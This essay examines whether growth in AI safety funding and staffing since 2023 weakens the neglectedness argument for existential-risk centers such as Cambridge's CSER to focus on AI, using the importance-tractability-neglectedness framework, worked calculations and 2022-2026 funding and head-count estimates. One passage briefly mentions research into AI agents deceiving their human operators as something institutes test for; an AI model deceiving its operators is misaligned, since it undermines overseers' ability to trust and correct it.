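# Does the growth of AI safety since 2023 weaken the case for existential-risk centers to focus on AI?

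## Existential-risk centers, their turn to AI, and the argument from neglectedness

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large worldwide harm, whether or not humanity could recover from it. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence are on most lists of both. Researchers usually specialize in one of these dangers, but a few work in broad-mandate centers, small research bodies founded to study several existential or global catastrophic risks together. There are only "a handful" of these centers, according to Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026). Over the past two decades, some of them put much of their effort into AI, partly because almost nobody else was working on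 its dangers. Since 2023, governments, large donors and the frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable general AI models) have taken up the subject, so that reason may no longer hold.

The main example is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, announced in November 2012 by the astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer who helped to found Skype. The University of Cambridge said the center would study technologies that might pose "extinction-level" risks, such as biotechnology, nanotechnology, extreme climate change and AI. *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction* (Coghlan, 2012) also listed nuclear war. The founders then had neither premises nor long-term funding, and a staff member of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute agreed to manage the center for its first months. According to that manager's *Update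 on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, Tallinn paid for the early lectures, workshops and grant-writing, a humanities research center at Cambridge took the project in, and the founders applied jointly with Oxford to the European Research Council for a five-year program called "A New Science of Existential Risk". In 2024 the center still listed its research areas as biological risks, environmental risks, AI, and extreme technological risk in general.

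Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was older. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, and it lasted nineteen years instead of the planned three. By its own account, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, which led to its closure on 16 April 2024. The closure is therefore poor evidence that a crowded AI field had made the institute redundant.

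Stephen Luby, a physician, and Paul Edwards, who had studied the role of computers in nuclear war and then spent thirty years on climate change, started the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative in 2020. It grew out of an undergraduate course on preventing human extinction. The course's four subjects were climate change, nuclear war, plague and uncontrollable AI, as Cooper Veit reported in the *Stanford Daily*. The physicist Daniel Holz founded the Existential Risk Laboratory at the University of Chicago a few years after the Cambridge announcement.

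The Cambridge founders gave two reasons at the start for giving AI special weight among the many subjects they could study. The first was the size of the stakes. Price took up I. J. Good's 1965 idea that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" and might leave human beings behind permanently. He compared humans to gorillas, which are dying out because people control their environment, even though people aren't hostile to them. Neither Price nor Tallinn claimed to know how likely such an outcome was. According to Loveless (2012), in *The Intelligence Stairway*, Tallinn argued in a Cambridge lecture earlier that year that the probability is unknown but above zero, which is enough to earn it attention. The second reason was that so few people were studying the risk. Price granted that the topic could seem like science fiction, but he saw a further danger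 in keeping real risks outside "serious" investigation for that sort of social reason; an eight-hundred-year-old university could lend the subject some respectability.

The argument from neglect, however, always applied to existential risks in general. The University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* describes the founding conviction that these risks need a great deal more scientific investigation than they get. A founder who reasoned that way in 2012 had grounds to put AI near the top of the list, but the same reasoning also justified reconsidering the list if the distribution of effort changed.

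### The turn to AI, and the events of 2023

The centers' turn to AI is clearest at Oxford. The institute's list of key papers has seventeen entries under AI safety and AI governance and four under biological risk. It has no heading for nuclear war or climate change, and two papers on the early history of the atomic bomb are filed under AI governance. The Cambridge center continued to cover a wider range of risks.

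Effective altruists, who try to work out from evidence which uses of money and careers do the most good, were drifting toward AI too. This matters to the centers because Open Philanthropy, the movement's dominant funder, has funded work at both Stanford and Cambridge. Todd (2024), in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, summarized more than 25 conversations, mostly with senior managers and researchers, and a reader complained that all but three of his points concerned AI. Todd replied that his impression was that over 60 percent of the movement's resources for catastrophic risk now went to AI safety or issues downstream of it, and that even people working on biological risk were largely focused on where AI and biology meet. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay by a worried insider, goes further and says the most prominent organizations were acting as if nothing but AI mattered.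 Both accounts are impressions, and they concern the movement rather than the centers, but they agree with each other.

Then other people arrived. Four events in 2023 mark the change:

- On 30 May a nonprofit released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the signatories named in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.
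- On 1 November, at Bletchley Park in England, the United States, China, the European Union and more than two dozen other countries recognized a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, in the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).
- During the same summit the American government announced an institute of its own to evaluate the most advanced models, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023).
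- On 2 November Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, and presented it in the UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) as the first state-backed organization devoted to the safety of advanced AI.

"Mainstreaming" here means the entry since 2023 of labs, governments, large donors and the public into work on AI risk or debate about it. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's farewell page, its research topics had survived "at the margins of a single philosophy department" and are now worked on at leading AI labs, government agencies, nonprofits and specialized research centers.

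These events do not by themselves show how much new effort went to existential risk. Signing a one-sentence statement does not commit anyone to further action. The Bletchley text covers bias, privacy and disinformation as well as catastrophe, and the British institute took on risks ranging from biased outputs to humanity losing control of AI systems completely. Money that entered "AI safety" after 2023 therefore did not necessarily go to existential risk, and anyone counting the new resources has to decide which part of them is relevant.

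### The argument in five premises

Effective altruists call a problem neglected when it receives few resources, and they treat neglectedness as a guide to how much an extra unit of money or labor would achieve. If neglectedness was part of the case for focusing on AI, then AI safety's move into the mainstream should weaken that case. Some people have already drawn this inference. *Reflections on EA & EAG following EAG London* (2024), written after an effective altruist conference, describes it as clear that AI safety is no longer neglected inside the movement, and possibly outside it too. The argument usually appears in fragments like this one. The full version, applied to existential-risk centers, is as follows.

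1. AI risk now receives far more resources than it did when the centers turned to it.
2. Extra resources achieve less as a field fills up.
3. A small center's AI work largely duplicates what others do.
4. Other grave risks have stayed neglected.
5. Broad-mandate centers can work on those other risks well.

Therefore the centers should move effort from AI back to the other risks.

The first premise concerns the number of people and amount of money in the field, and there is little dispute that both have grown. Todd reported a big increase in the number of people working on AI safety, partly from newcomers and partly from organizations that had moved staff from other problems. The second premise assumes that sensible funders and researchers take the best opportunities first, leaving worse ones for those who come later. Todd's conversations give this a little support, since they led him to think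 that especially neglected causes, interventions and skills had become harder to find. He still listed several gaps within AI, including the misuse of AI, the concentration of power, and the problems that would remain even if AI systems reliably did what their makers intended.

Premise 3 is about a particular center and has to be judged project by project. For example, students in Chicago's summer program have studied situational awareness and deception in AI agents, and the British institute's founding paper lists the ability to deceive human operators among the first things the institute meant to test for. The institute also got priority access to a national supercomputer, according to the UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. If both groups ran the same kind of test on the same kind of model, the students would probably add little to the science, though they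 might learn a lot. But the institute also promised to focus on research that academia and industry cannot do or are not doing. If it keeps that promise, it will avoid repeating a center's work, but it will also fill some of the gaps that a small center might otherwise have filled.

The fourth premise looks plausible at least for nuclear war, which by Todd's account was getting almost no money from effective altruists. It is much less obvious for climate change. The "other" risks are in very different positions, and a center that left AI would still have to choose among them. These centers were founded to study a broad range of risks, which is some reason to believe premise 5, but the staff they have hired since may not be able to do good work on volcanoes or arms control.

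Even if we grant all five premises, the conclusion does not quite follow, because they leave out how large the dangers are. A reader of the London reflections objected that a crowd at a conference cannot show that AI safety gets enough attention unless someone first judges how much it should get. An answer in an older forum thread, *Is AI safety still neglected*, made the same objection with numbers. If AI is ten times as large a problem as biological risk, and each doubling of resources produces the same amount of progress, then AI should have ten times the resources, and it can be far less neglected than biological risk without being overfunded. (The answer's estimate of fewer than 200 full-time people in the whole field is now out of date, but the reasoning does not depend on it.) The argument must therefore also assume that the danger from AI has not outgrown the effort against it.

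### Who disputes what

The camps in this debate part company at different premises.

- Effective altruists who favor AI tend to attack premise 2, as Todd did when he argued in 2024 that an extra grant to AI safety had become more valuable than before, because fundable projects had multiplied while donors had less to give.
- People who expect very powerful systems soon accept premise 1 as a count and deny that it settles anything, since on their view the danger has grown faster than the resources.
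- Staff at the centers resist premise 3, and Holz gives the reason when he tells Physics Today that the worry about AI is generally "AI plus something else", such as nuclear command and control, infrastructure or disinformation.
- Critics outside the field, who complained in 2023 that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from the harm AI systems already do, would rewrite premise 4, because for them the neglected problem is that present harm.

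Todd leaned toward thinking AI safety and global catastrophic biological risks more pressing than nuclear security, even though he reported how little money nuclear security gets. So he accepted something like premise 4 for nuclear war but did not accept the conclusion, on grounds of importance. His ranking does not favor AI over every alternative, however, since biological risk is also one of the subjects a broad-mandate center might return to.

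How well the argument holds up also depends heavily on which conclusion it is meant to support. The strong conclusion is that centers should leave AI to the labs, the institutes and the big funders. The weak one is that AI is no longer the automatic choice, so a center with one post to fill should compare an AI researcher with a specialist in pandemics or nuclear winter before choosing. The weak conclusion requires premises 1 and 2 to be true only to the extent that the comparison is worth making, and a center could accept it and still hire the AI researcher after comparing them.

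The strong conclusion depends on all five premises and the unstated one about the size of the danger. It would fail for any center doing AI work that nobody else was doing. If Holz is right about "AI plus something else", it may also be hard to carry out, because a center that gave up AI and went back to studying nuclear war would soon have to consider AI's role in the command systems.

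## How neglectedness enters a choice between risks

A center deciding whether to hire an AI researcher or a pandemic specialist has no obvious common measure of success for the two jobs. Effective altruists usually make such comparisons by asking how important, how tractable and how neglected each problem is. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, created this framework. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, then made it quantitative with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute.

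80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* starts from what a center would ideally know, the expected good done by one more unit of resources. The unit may be a dollar or a year of someone's work. That is hard to estimate directly, so 80,000 Hours breaks it into three ratios, which *Against neglectedness*, an essay critical of the method, spells out:

- Scale = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
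- Solvability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage growth in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage growth in resources ÷ each added person or dollar

Scale and solvability are other names for importance and tractability. When the three ratios are multiplied, the share solved and the percentage growth in resources cancel out, leaving the good done per added person or dollar. To use the formula, a center has to estimate how much better the world would be if the problem were solved, what share of the problem a doubling of resources would solve, and how many resources the problem already gets. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (80,000 Hours, 2017) introduced the use of a doubling; before that, solvability was a qualitative score.

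The formula includes neglectedness because the best opportunities are taken first, which is also the reason behind premise 2. Vaccinating children is extremely effective, but governments and the Gates Foundation already pursue it vigorously, so a new donor is less likely to find a top opportunity there. 80,000 Hours adds that low spending is a good sign only if others are ignoring the problem for bad reasons. In 2012 the Cambridge founders thought AI's association with science fiction was one such reason. That explanation is much weaker now that governments sign declarations on the subject.

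80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two points stand for a factor of ten. A problem with $100 million a year of direct spending gets 6 points for neglectedness, and one with $1 billion gets 4. 80,000 Hours treats a four-point difference in total score as grounds for reasonable confidence, and a difference of three or less as a close call. Tenfold growth in AI funding would therefore lower AI's score by two points, enough to turn a four-point lead over another risk into a close call but not to reverse it.

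### Logarithmic returns

80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling of resources produces equal progress, as the older forum answer assumed. Suppose the value of all the work on a problem is k × ln(R), where R is the resources it receives and k is a constant for that problem. Raising R from $1 million to $2 million adds k × ln 2, or about 0.69k. Raising it from $1 billion to $2 billion adds the same amount but costs a thousand times as much. The value of the next dollar is the slope of the curve, k/R. Of the three ratios, scale times solvability gives k, and neglectedness is 1/R.

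A funder dividing a fixed budget between two problems gains by moving money to whichever has the higher k/R. Each dollar moved raises that problem's R and so lowers its k/R, until k₁/R₁ = k₂/R₂, or equivalently R₁/R₂ = k₁/k₂. The best division of resources is therefore proportional to k. If one problem has fifty times the k of another, it should get fifty times the money, and if it has only twenty-five times as much, it is still the better place for the next dollar.

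In a series of posts for the Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that in any field made up of many disparate problems, returns will tend to grow with the logarithm of resources "over a reasonable range". The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had reached the same rule in 1978 from the history of science, where first-rate discoveries arrived at a steady pace while resources grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States show the same pattern, though Cotton-Barratt concedes that the exhaustion of easy discoveries may not be the whole explanation.

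He also shows how one could estimate k. If spending on medical research grows by 3 percent a year, and the research adds six months of healthy life expectancy per decade, then each 3 percent increase in spending adds about 0.6 months. By the same arithmetic, a doubling would add about fourteen months. AI safety has no measure of progress equivalent to life expectancy, so nobody can estimate its k from past data in this way, and every figure for it is a judgment.

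The rule may also fit young fields badly. Cotton-Barratt expects it to fail at the start of a field, when returns may be higher than the logarithm predicts, and near the end, when they may be lower. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number and found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields but a square-root relationship in new ones. Cotton-Barratt is unsure how well such a count tracks progress. If progress follows a square-root curve, the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the square root of R, so tenfold growth divides it by about three instead of ten. If AI safety is still young in this sense, the second premise of the argument against focusing on AI holds, but the growth since 2023 has weakened the case for focusing on AI less than the logarithm implies.

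### A worked example: AI and biological risk

In June 2023, Rockwell asked other effective altruists for a shared standard for judging when AI safety ("AIS") was no longer neglected (*What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected?*). A commenter called Linch replied with a calculation comparing AI with biological risk. The figures were rough even then and did not account for I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, but they show how the formula behaves.

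This example assumes that AI safety receives $0.3 billion a year and work on existential biological risk receives $1 billion. It also assumes that AI's importance and tractability combined are ten times biology's, so AI's k is 10 and biology's is 1. The next dollar is then worth about 33 times as much in AI (10/0.3) as in biology (1/1). If AI spending rises to $3 billion and nothing else changes, the ratio drops to 3.3 to 1, and at $10 billion the next dollar is worth the same in both. The table repeats the calculation for other weights, where "weight" means AI's k divided by biology's.

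| Weight on AI | Ratio at $0.3 billion of AI spending | Ratio at $3 billion | Ratio at $10 billion | Break-even AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 0.33 | 0.1 | $1 billion |
| 10 | 33 | 3.3 | 1 | $10 billion |
| 20 | 67 | 6.7 | 2 | $20 billion |
| 100 | 333 | 33 | 10 | $100 billion |

The break-even point for AI spending is the weight multiplied by what biology receives. Someone who thinks the two risks are equally important and tractable should prefer biology once AI spending passes $1 billion, while someone with a weight of 100 should still prefer AI at $99 billion. Linch mentioned people who put the weight at much more than 100, but had not found their arguments convincing. People's weights differ by at least as much as spending could plausibly grow, so the growth in spending cannot settle the choice alone.

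The two parts of the weight, size and tractability, don't vary equally, which helps a little. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that if returns are logarithmic, most problems are within a factor of 100 of each other in tractability, whereas one problem can easily be 300 times the size of another. A skeptic who calls AI safety a hundred times less tractable than pandemic prevention is therefore making a strong claim, and has to show that pandemic prevention is unusually tractable, that returns are far from logarithmic, or that AI safety has no feasible approach. Some people do hold the last position.

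The spending figures were uncertain too. Another commenter, Thomas Larsen, estimated that AI safety received at least $200 million in 2022. He added up grants from Open Philanthropy, perhaps $100 million from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that year, and about $50 million of safety work inside the labs. Eli Rose, who worked at Open Philanthropy, wanted to include part of its spending on community building, and Linch settled on about $300 million. That total was not directly comparable with the $1 billion for biology, which was "quality-adjusted", meaning marked down for money that does little about the worst risks. 80,000 Hours had put quality-adjusted spending on AI safety in the tens of millions, apparently for 2020. Using $30 million instead of $300 million would make the opening ratio 333 to 1, but it would not change the break-even point, which does not depend on current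 AI safety spending.

If AI safety is closer to Wagner-Döbler's new fields, its returns may follow a square-root curve. With both problems on such curves and AI still ten times as valuable at equal spending, an extra dollar for AI safety is at first worth about 18 times as much as one for the other problem. The ratio is still about 3 to 1 when AI safety spending reaches $10 billion, and it falls to 1 only at $100 billion. Changing the shape of the curve therefore moves the break-even point as far as changing the weight tenfold.

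Linch chose biology partly because it can absorb a lot of money, which matters to a large funder. A small center doesn't need that much room for funding, so it can consider problems that would run out of good projects after a few grants. Suppose AI receives $3 billion a year and some obscure risk receives $10 million. The next dollar does more good on the obscure risk if its k is more than 1/300 of AI's. So in theory, the best alternatives to AI for a center's next post may be problems much smaller than pandemics.

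At $1 billion of AI spending and a weight of 10, AI still comes out ahead by 10 to 1, but Linch thought that a generally talented person with a moderate comparative advantage in biology should already choose biology. Expecting a moderate advantage to offset a tenfold difference is demanding but not absurd, since 80,000 Hours says the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median one. A 3 to 1 ratio between problems can easily matter less than whom the center can hire.

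### Rival tests of "no longer neglected"

Others in Rockwell's thread had quite different standards. Jackson Wagner would call AI safety neglected until it looked like the global campaign against climate change or the American defense establishment. He pictured governments spending hundreds of billions of dollars, tens of thousands of people working on strategy and law, backup plans, and many employees who don't think of themselves as altruists. He also wanted the world to be at least plausibly on track to deal with the problem.

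By that test AI safety will be neglected for a long time, whatever happens to the other risks. But a center can't use the test to decide where to put its next post. With a weight of 10, AI and biology break even at $10 billion, far below what Wagner would accept as enough, so both would then be neglected by his standard. Wagner recognized this limit, and suggested that people who say AI safety is no longer neglected may only mean that it is no longer "automatically" the most effective thing to work on regardless of one's other talents. He allowed that this could be true for some people.

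One relatively easy way to check whether a risk is still neglected is to count the people working on it. Carl Shulman said to watch whether media attention would lead to more than a few hundred people working on AI safety itself, and whether governments would put safety ahead of competing goals like winning a race. He cited Covid-19 as a discouraging precedent. It did not end the neglect of catastrophic pandemics, as one might have expected. Congress turned down what he called a pretty good prevention bill from the Biden administration, and engineered pandemics still got little political attention. Another commenter, harfe, gave 15,000 full-time scientists as an example of the kind of answer Rockwell wanted, without endorsing the number.

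Any such figure depends on whom we count. Vasco Grilo asked Shulman whether the few hundred specialists matter so much that everyone else's efforts are negligible. Shulman answered that specialists do whole categories of work that the broader world isn't trying, and that this work has its own diminishing returns. If he is right, the R in k/R should be what the world spends on the kind of work a center would do, which may have grown much less than spending on AI safety as a whole. But k must then shrink to match, because a center that counts only the people doing its kind of work can't also count the whole danger from AI.

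One proposal in the thread was to judge neglectedness by results instead, calling AI safety neglected until solutions are on track to arrive in time. Rose objected that this confuses neglect with the chance of success, which belongs under tractability. His objection seems right, because the number of people working on a problem doesn't by itself determine whether they solve it.

Under Linch's relative test, AI safety stops being the most neglected problem for its importance when its k/R falls to that of the next best problem. Linch called this a very high bar to stay above and pointed out that AI safety might still be extremely neglected in absolute terms with spending of $10 billion a year. The relative test is the one that matters for a center choosing between risks, because the center has to assign its money and staff to some risk.

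*Reflections on EA & EAG following EAG London* included a claim about how neglected AI safety is, which the writer struck out after readers objected. The writer accepted that the relevant measure was neglect in the world, not within effective altruism, and said the complaint should have been that AI safety took up too much of the movement. One objector believed there were still far fewer people working full time on AI safety than on advancing the technology. Another thought that technical research had become much less neglected while governance remained extremely neglected, so a single verdict on "AI safety" may hide a large difference between its parts.

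### Start-up costs and thresholds

The curve k × ln(R) is steepest where R is smallest, so the formula gives the most weight to problems that almost nobody works on. This may be wrong for a new field, which needs some data, a few people who can check each other's work and somebody in government who will read the results. The first dollars may buy little else. As Feng explains, the formula relies on a concave curve, one that gets less steep as inputs grow, but a field with high set-up costs starts out with a curve that gets steeper. *A cause can be too neglected* recommends judging a problem by the impact that would be possible after someone has paid the set-up costs and invested more.

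80,000 Hours concedes that returns might increase at very small scales, but thinks this is more likely within an organization than across a whole problem. It also argues that early work on an untouched problem has extra value because the problem may turn out to be more solvable than expected. Neither reply does much to support a center's plan to put one researcher on the obscure risk with $10 million a year, because the center is itself a very small organization and one researcher may never get past the set-up stage. A center that can hire three researchers might do better to put all three on one risk.

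Money and people can also run short separately. A commenter on *Against neglectedness* suggested treating effective resources as the square root of funding times the square root of talent. Putting that into the logarithmic formula gives a value of (k/2) × (ln F + ln T), where F is funding and T is the number of skilled people. The value of one more person is then k/(2T), which does not depend on funding. On this model, more money for AI safety does not change the value of an extra researcher unless it brings in more researchers. Under 80,000 Hours' own rubric, users instead score a problem by whichever input is most plentiful. The difference is considerable for centers, which contribute mainly labor, and it makes the number of people in AI safety more informative than the budget.

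A different difficulty arises with problems where partial progress is worth little. *Against neglectedness* calls these "clustered value problems" and gives as examples eradicating a disease, inventing a vaccine, and designing a safe AI if any error would be fatal. Someone has to do all the work leading up to the breakthrough, both easy and hard, so an hour of early work is worth the same as an hour of later work. If AI safety is like this, the people who entered the field after 2023 have not reduced the value of joining it.

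The objection is much weaker because nobody knows how much work the breakthrough requires. Suppose the required total is equally likely to be between $1 billion and $2 billion, between $2 billion and $4 billion, or between $4 billion and $8 billion. Each doubling of resources then adds the same chance of success, so the expected value of the work again follows a logarithm, even though the problem is all or nothing. Cotton-Barratt drew this conclusion for single problems of unknown difficulty before he extended it to whole fields. The objection still applies for anyone who thinks they know roughly where the threshold is. If AI safety needed $10 billion and had $9 billion, the last billion would be worth more than all the others.

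### Resources that have not arrived yet

R, the resources going to a risk, is usually measured by this year's spending. For a risk that may be decades away, the total that people will spend before it arrives is a better measure, but 80,000 Hours says it has no general way to account for the difference. It advises considering where resources are heading as well as where they are today.

Toby Ord addressed this question in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), when AI safety was tiny. His main worry was "nearsightedness", meaning that people working on a distant danger may choose the wrong danger, focus on the wrong part of it, or do work that mainstream AI research would have done anyway. Based on surveys available then, he placed most of the AI risk 25 to 35 years away and thought specific research might be worth less than a tenth of what the same research would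 be worth later. He thought labor that made the movement grow or improved its direction might be worth ten times as much as ordinary labor. Some work also has to start early because each stage depends on the one before, though Ord was least sure of this consideration.

Ord's reasoning complicates the argument from crowding, because direct research becomes more valuable as a danger gets closer and people understand it better. Over the same years, new money makes each extra researcher less valuable. The formula includes only the second effect, and it is an empirical question which effect is larger for AI.

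Ord's readers in 2014 were less willing to put research off. One argued that a movement needs some real research to gather around, because talk about doing research attracts people who like talking about it. Another pointed out that if AI might arrive in ten years or in fifty, early work would be a larger share of the total in the ten-year case. An example with invented figures shows why this second point is stronger than it looks. Suppose the total spent before very powerful systems arrive is equally likely to be $2 billion or $50 billion, and a dollar spent now is worth k divided by that total in billions. The dollar is then worth 0.26k on average, the same as if the total were certain to be about $3.8 billion, even though the average total is $26 billion. The prospect of much more money later should therefore discourage a center less than the average forecast suggests, at least if its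 work would be useful if time is short. In a more recent essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to pin down when AI will arrive and that the whole portfolio of work should reflect this.

### Counting tractability twice

*Against neglectedness* makes a more basic objection to the three ratios. Their middle terms cancel, so the values of those terms don't affect the answer, and any other quantity could take their place. The essay adds that "% increase in resources" depends on what other people gave. A $100 donation to a charity that already has $100,000 increases its resources by 0.1 percent, while a $200 donation to one with $1 million increases them by only 0.02 percent. If a problem has no resources, calculating the percentage increase requires dividing by zero.

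The terms are meant to cancel, leaving good done per dollar, which is what people want to know. Splitting that quantity into ratios is useful if people can estimate the parts more reliably than the whole. 80,000 Hours told the essay's author that solvability is an elasticity, the percentage by which the solution advances when resources rise by one percent. Under that definition, the donor example does not undermine the formula, because the falling percentage represents diminishing returns. To avoid dividing by zero, 80,000 Hours assumes that at least $1 million goes toward any problem unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

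The only part of the complaint that survives is a warning about how people fill in the terms. In the worked example with a weight of 10, the ratio falls from 33 to 3.3 when AI spending rises from $0.3 billion to $3 billion. That fall already accounts for the easy projects being gone. A center director who notices that the remaining problems are harder, and so cuts AI's tractability by a further factor of ten, counts the same difficulty twice, gets 0.33, and moves the post to biology by mistake. Tractability in the formula means progress per doubling, which stays the same on a logarithmic curve as the field fills up. The director should lower it only for a separate reason, such as evidence that the main lines of research don't work.

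The opposite mistake overstates the case for AI by making the field look more neglected than it is. According to *ITN 201*, a 2025 guide to such estimates, people sometimes define a problem broadly when they judge its importance and narrowly when they add up the spending on it. For example, someone might judge the importance of AI safety by the whole danger from AI but count only grants from effective altruists, leaving out labs and governments. This error was fairly small in 2022, when the labs accounted for perhaps a quarter of Larsen's total, but it grows with every new institute and lab team that the count leaves out.

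### Does neglect predict marginal value?

Caspar Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, distinguished three meanings of the word. It can mean that more resources would lead to more promising projects, that you care about the problem much more than society does, or that few people and dollars go to it. Only the first directly concerns what an extra dollar achieves. The other two are proxies, and Oesterheld thinks most people use them because they are easier to measure. Inferring a high marginal value from a low head count requires knowing the scale and shape of the returns curve, which differ between problems.

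*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that even diminishing returns don't guarantee a link between neglect and impact. In the earlier algebra, if funders had already divided their money in proportion to k, k/R would be the same everywhere. A small field would then be small because its k was low, and we could learn nothing from its size about the value of joining it. Neglect is informative only to the extent that other people have made mistakes, which is why 80,000 Hours has its condition about bad reasons. Its example is future generations, whose interests it thinks society greatly undervalues. That would help explain a shortage of money for every existential risk, so it gives no reason to prefer one to another.

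Some critics prefer causes that already have many supporters. *Neglectedness is overrated* cites the abolition of slavery, which came through mass mobilization and alliances between religious groups at a time when slavery was highly profitable. The example shows that extra supporters can be worth more when there are already many, at least in politics. But it is a single success, chosen after the fact, and it doesn't show how much an early abolitionist achieved compared with a late one. The example probably matters less for a center that mostly writes papers than for one that advises legislators.

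Defenders of the framework mostly concede that it is imperfect and ask what people would use instead. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* (2025) accepts that we should ideally predict the whole returns curve, including what later resources would achieve. It says that since we rarely know the curve, the best available method is usually to pick the best next step and add some intuition. When a reader of *Against neglectedness* asked whether 80,000 Hours had dealt with Oesterheld's points, the reply was that the points probably narrow the gap between AI safety and climate change without reversing the order, and that 80,000 Hours' overall view of the gap was already narrower than the formula implied. If that is right, the ratios in the table are too extreme in both directions, and a center should be less confident than the figures suggest in a calculated lead of 33 to 1 for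 AI or 300 to 1 for some risk that hardly anyone studies.

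## How much work on AI risk has grown since 2023

Nobody has a single total for the resources that go to AI risk. Different people count staff, grants, government budgets and lab spending, and they disagree about what AI safety is. Some of the money appears in two or three of these counts as it passes to researchers, so the counts are better kept separate than added together. All of them have grown since 2022, but by very different amounts.

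### People

The fullest head count dates from September 2025. Its compiler used Google and an AI research tool to find organizations, visited their websites, and estimated how many full-time staff at each worked on AI safety. The totals were about 600 people in technical research at 68 active organizations and about 500 in governance, policy and advocacy at 45. The same compiler's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. These estimates suggest that the field grew from 400 people to about 1,100 in three years, a factor of 2.75.

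Some of that growth probably reflects a better search. Of the 489 people on the governance list, 294 were at organizations that already existed in 2022, when the compiler had counted only 100 people. Either those organizations roughly tripled in size or the first count missed many of their staff. Across both lists, about 440 people worked at organizations that started in 2023 or later. If the older organizations had not grown at all, the field would have had around 660 people in 2022 and would have grown 1.7-fold since then. That estimate is a minimum, since some of the older organizations must have hired.

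The staff figures for single organizations are rough too. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the list credits with ten technical staff, estimated eighteen. The British institute has 50 technical staff on the list and more than 100 by the AI Security Institute's own account. Apart Research, a small research group, appears twice, once with ten people and once with forty. There are also errors in the other direction. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge neighbor of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, counts for 25 people, though someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very powerful AI. (The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk itself counts for three.)

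The more serious gap is that a list of organizations leaves out anyone who studies AI safety at a university but doesn't belong to a group that uses the name. Conference papers give some idea of how many there are. Another project had a language model read the title and abstract of every paper accepted at the three main machine learning conferences since 2019 and pick out the ones on AI safety. It found 48 in 2022, 101 in 2023, 370 in 2024, 744 in 2025 and 999 so far in 2026, with one of the three conferences still to come. The conferences also grew a great deal, so the share of papers on AI safety is a fairer measure. It rose from 1 percent in 2022 to 8.3 percent in 2026.

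Only about 150 of the 2026 papers had a traceable connection to a known safety organization or funder, compared with five of nine papers in 2019. Most of the new research therefore comes from outside the organizations included in the head count, so 1,100 underestimates how many people now do work that a reader would recognize as AI safety. It may still be about right for the number who do it because they are worried about catastrophe.

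### Philanthropy

Subtracting Larsen's $50 million for the labs from the 2022 estimates in Rockwell's thread leaves $150 million to $250 million from donors, but this baseline is unreliable. The Open Philanthropy grants that Larsen listed add up to $78 million, although he gave their sum as about $65 million. Rose found $155 million for AI safety and community building together in Open Philanthropy's public database, and guessed that $115 million of it should count. FTX's money also made 2022 an unusual year, so Larsen expected funding in 2023 to be much lower.

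The best recent list of AI safety funders is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest by the grantmaking platform Manifund that covers thirteen funders, including Manifund itself. Its figures for 2025 add up to about $570 million, and its projections for 2026 to about $1.85 billion. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its funding for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and an expected total of more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

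A few of the expected amounts for 2026 are soft:

- $250 million is a guess about the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 and by 1 November 2026 had not published a list of its AI grants.
- $45 million is for Lightcone Commons, a new grant round whose named backers include people and funds that appear elsewhere on the list.
- $200 million for Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, was a target in hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. The July version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) had instead doubled a half-year rise in Longview's published total, which would give about $350 million.
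- $64 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund treats every grant as an AI grant. In 2025 about $29 million of its $34.33 million went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

Without the OpenAI Foundation and Lightcone Commons, the total for 2026 is a little over $1.5 billion. That total counts commitments, which will pay for work over multiple years. For example, Coefficient Giving recently awarded more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. The amount of research people did in 2026 must therefore have grown by less than the amount donors committed.

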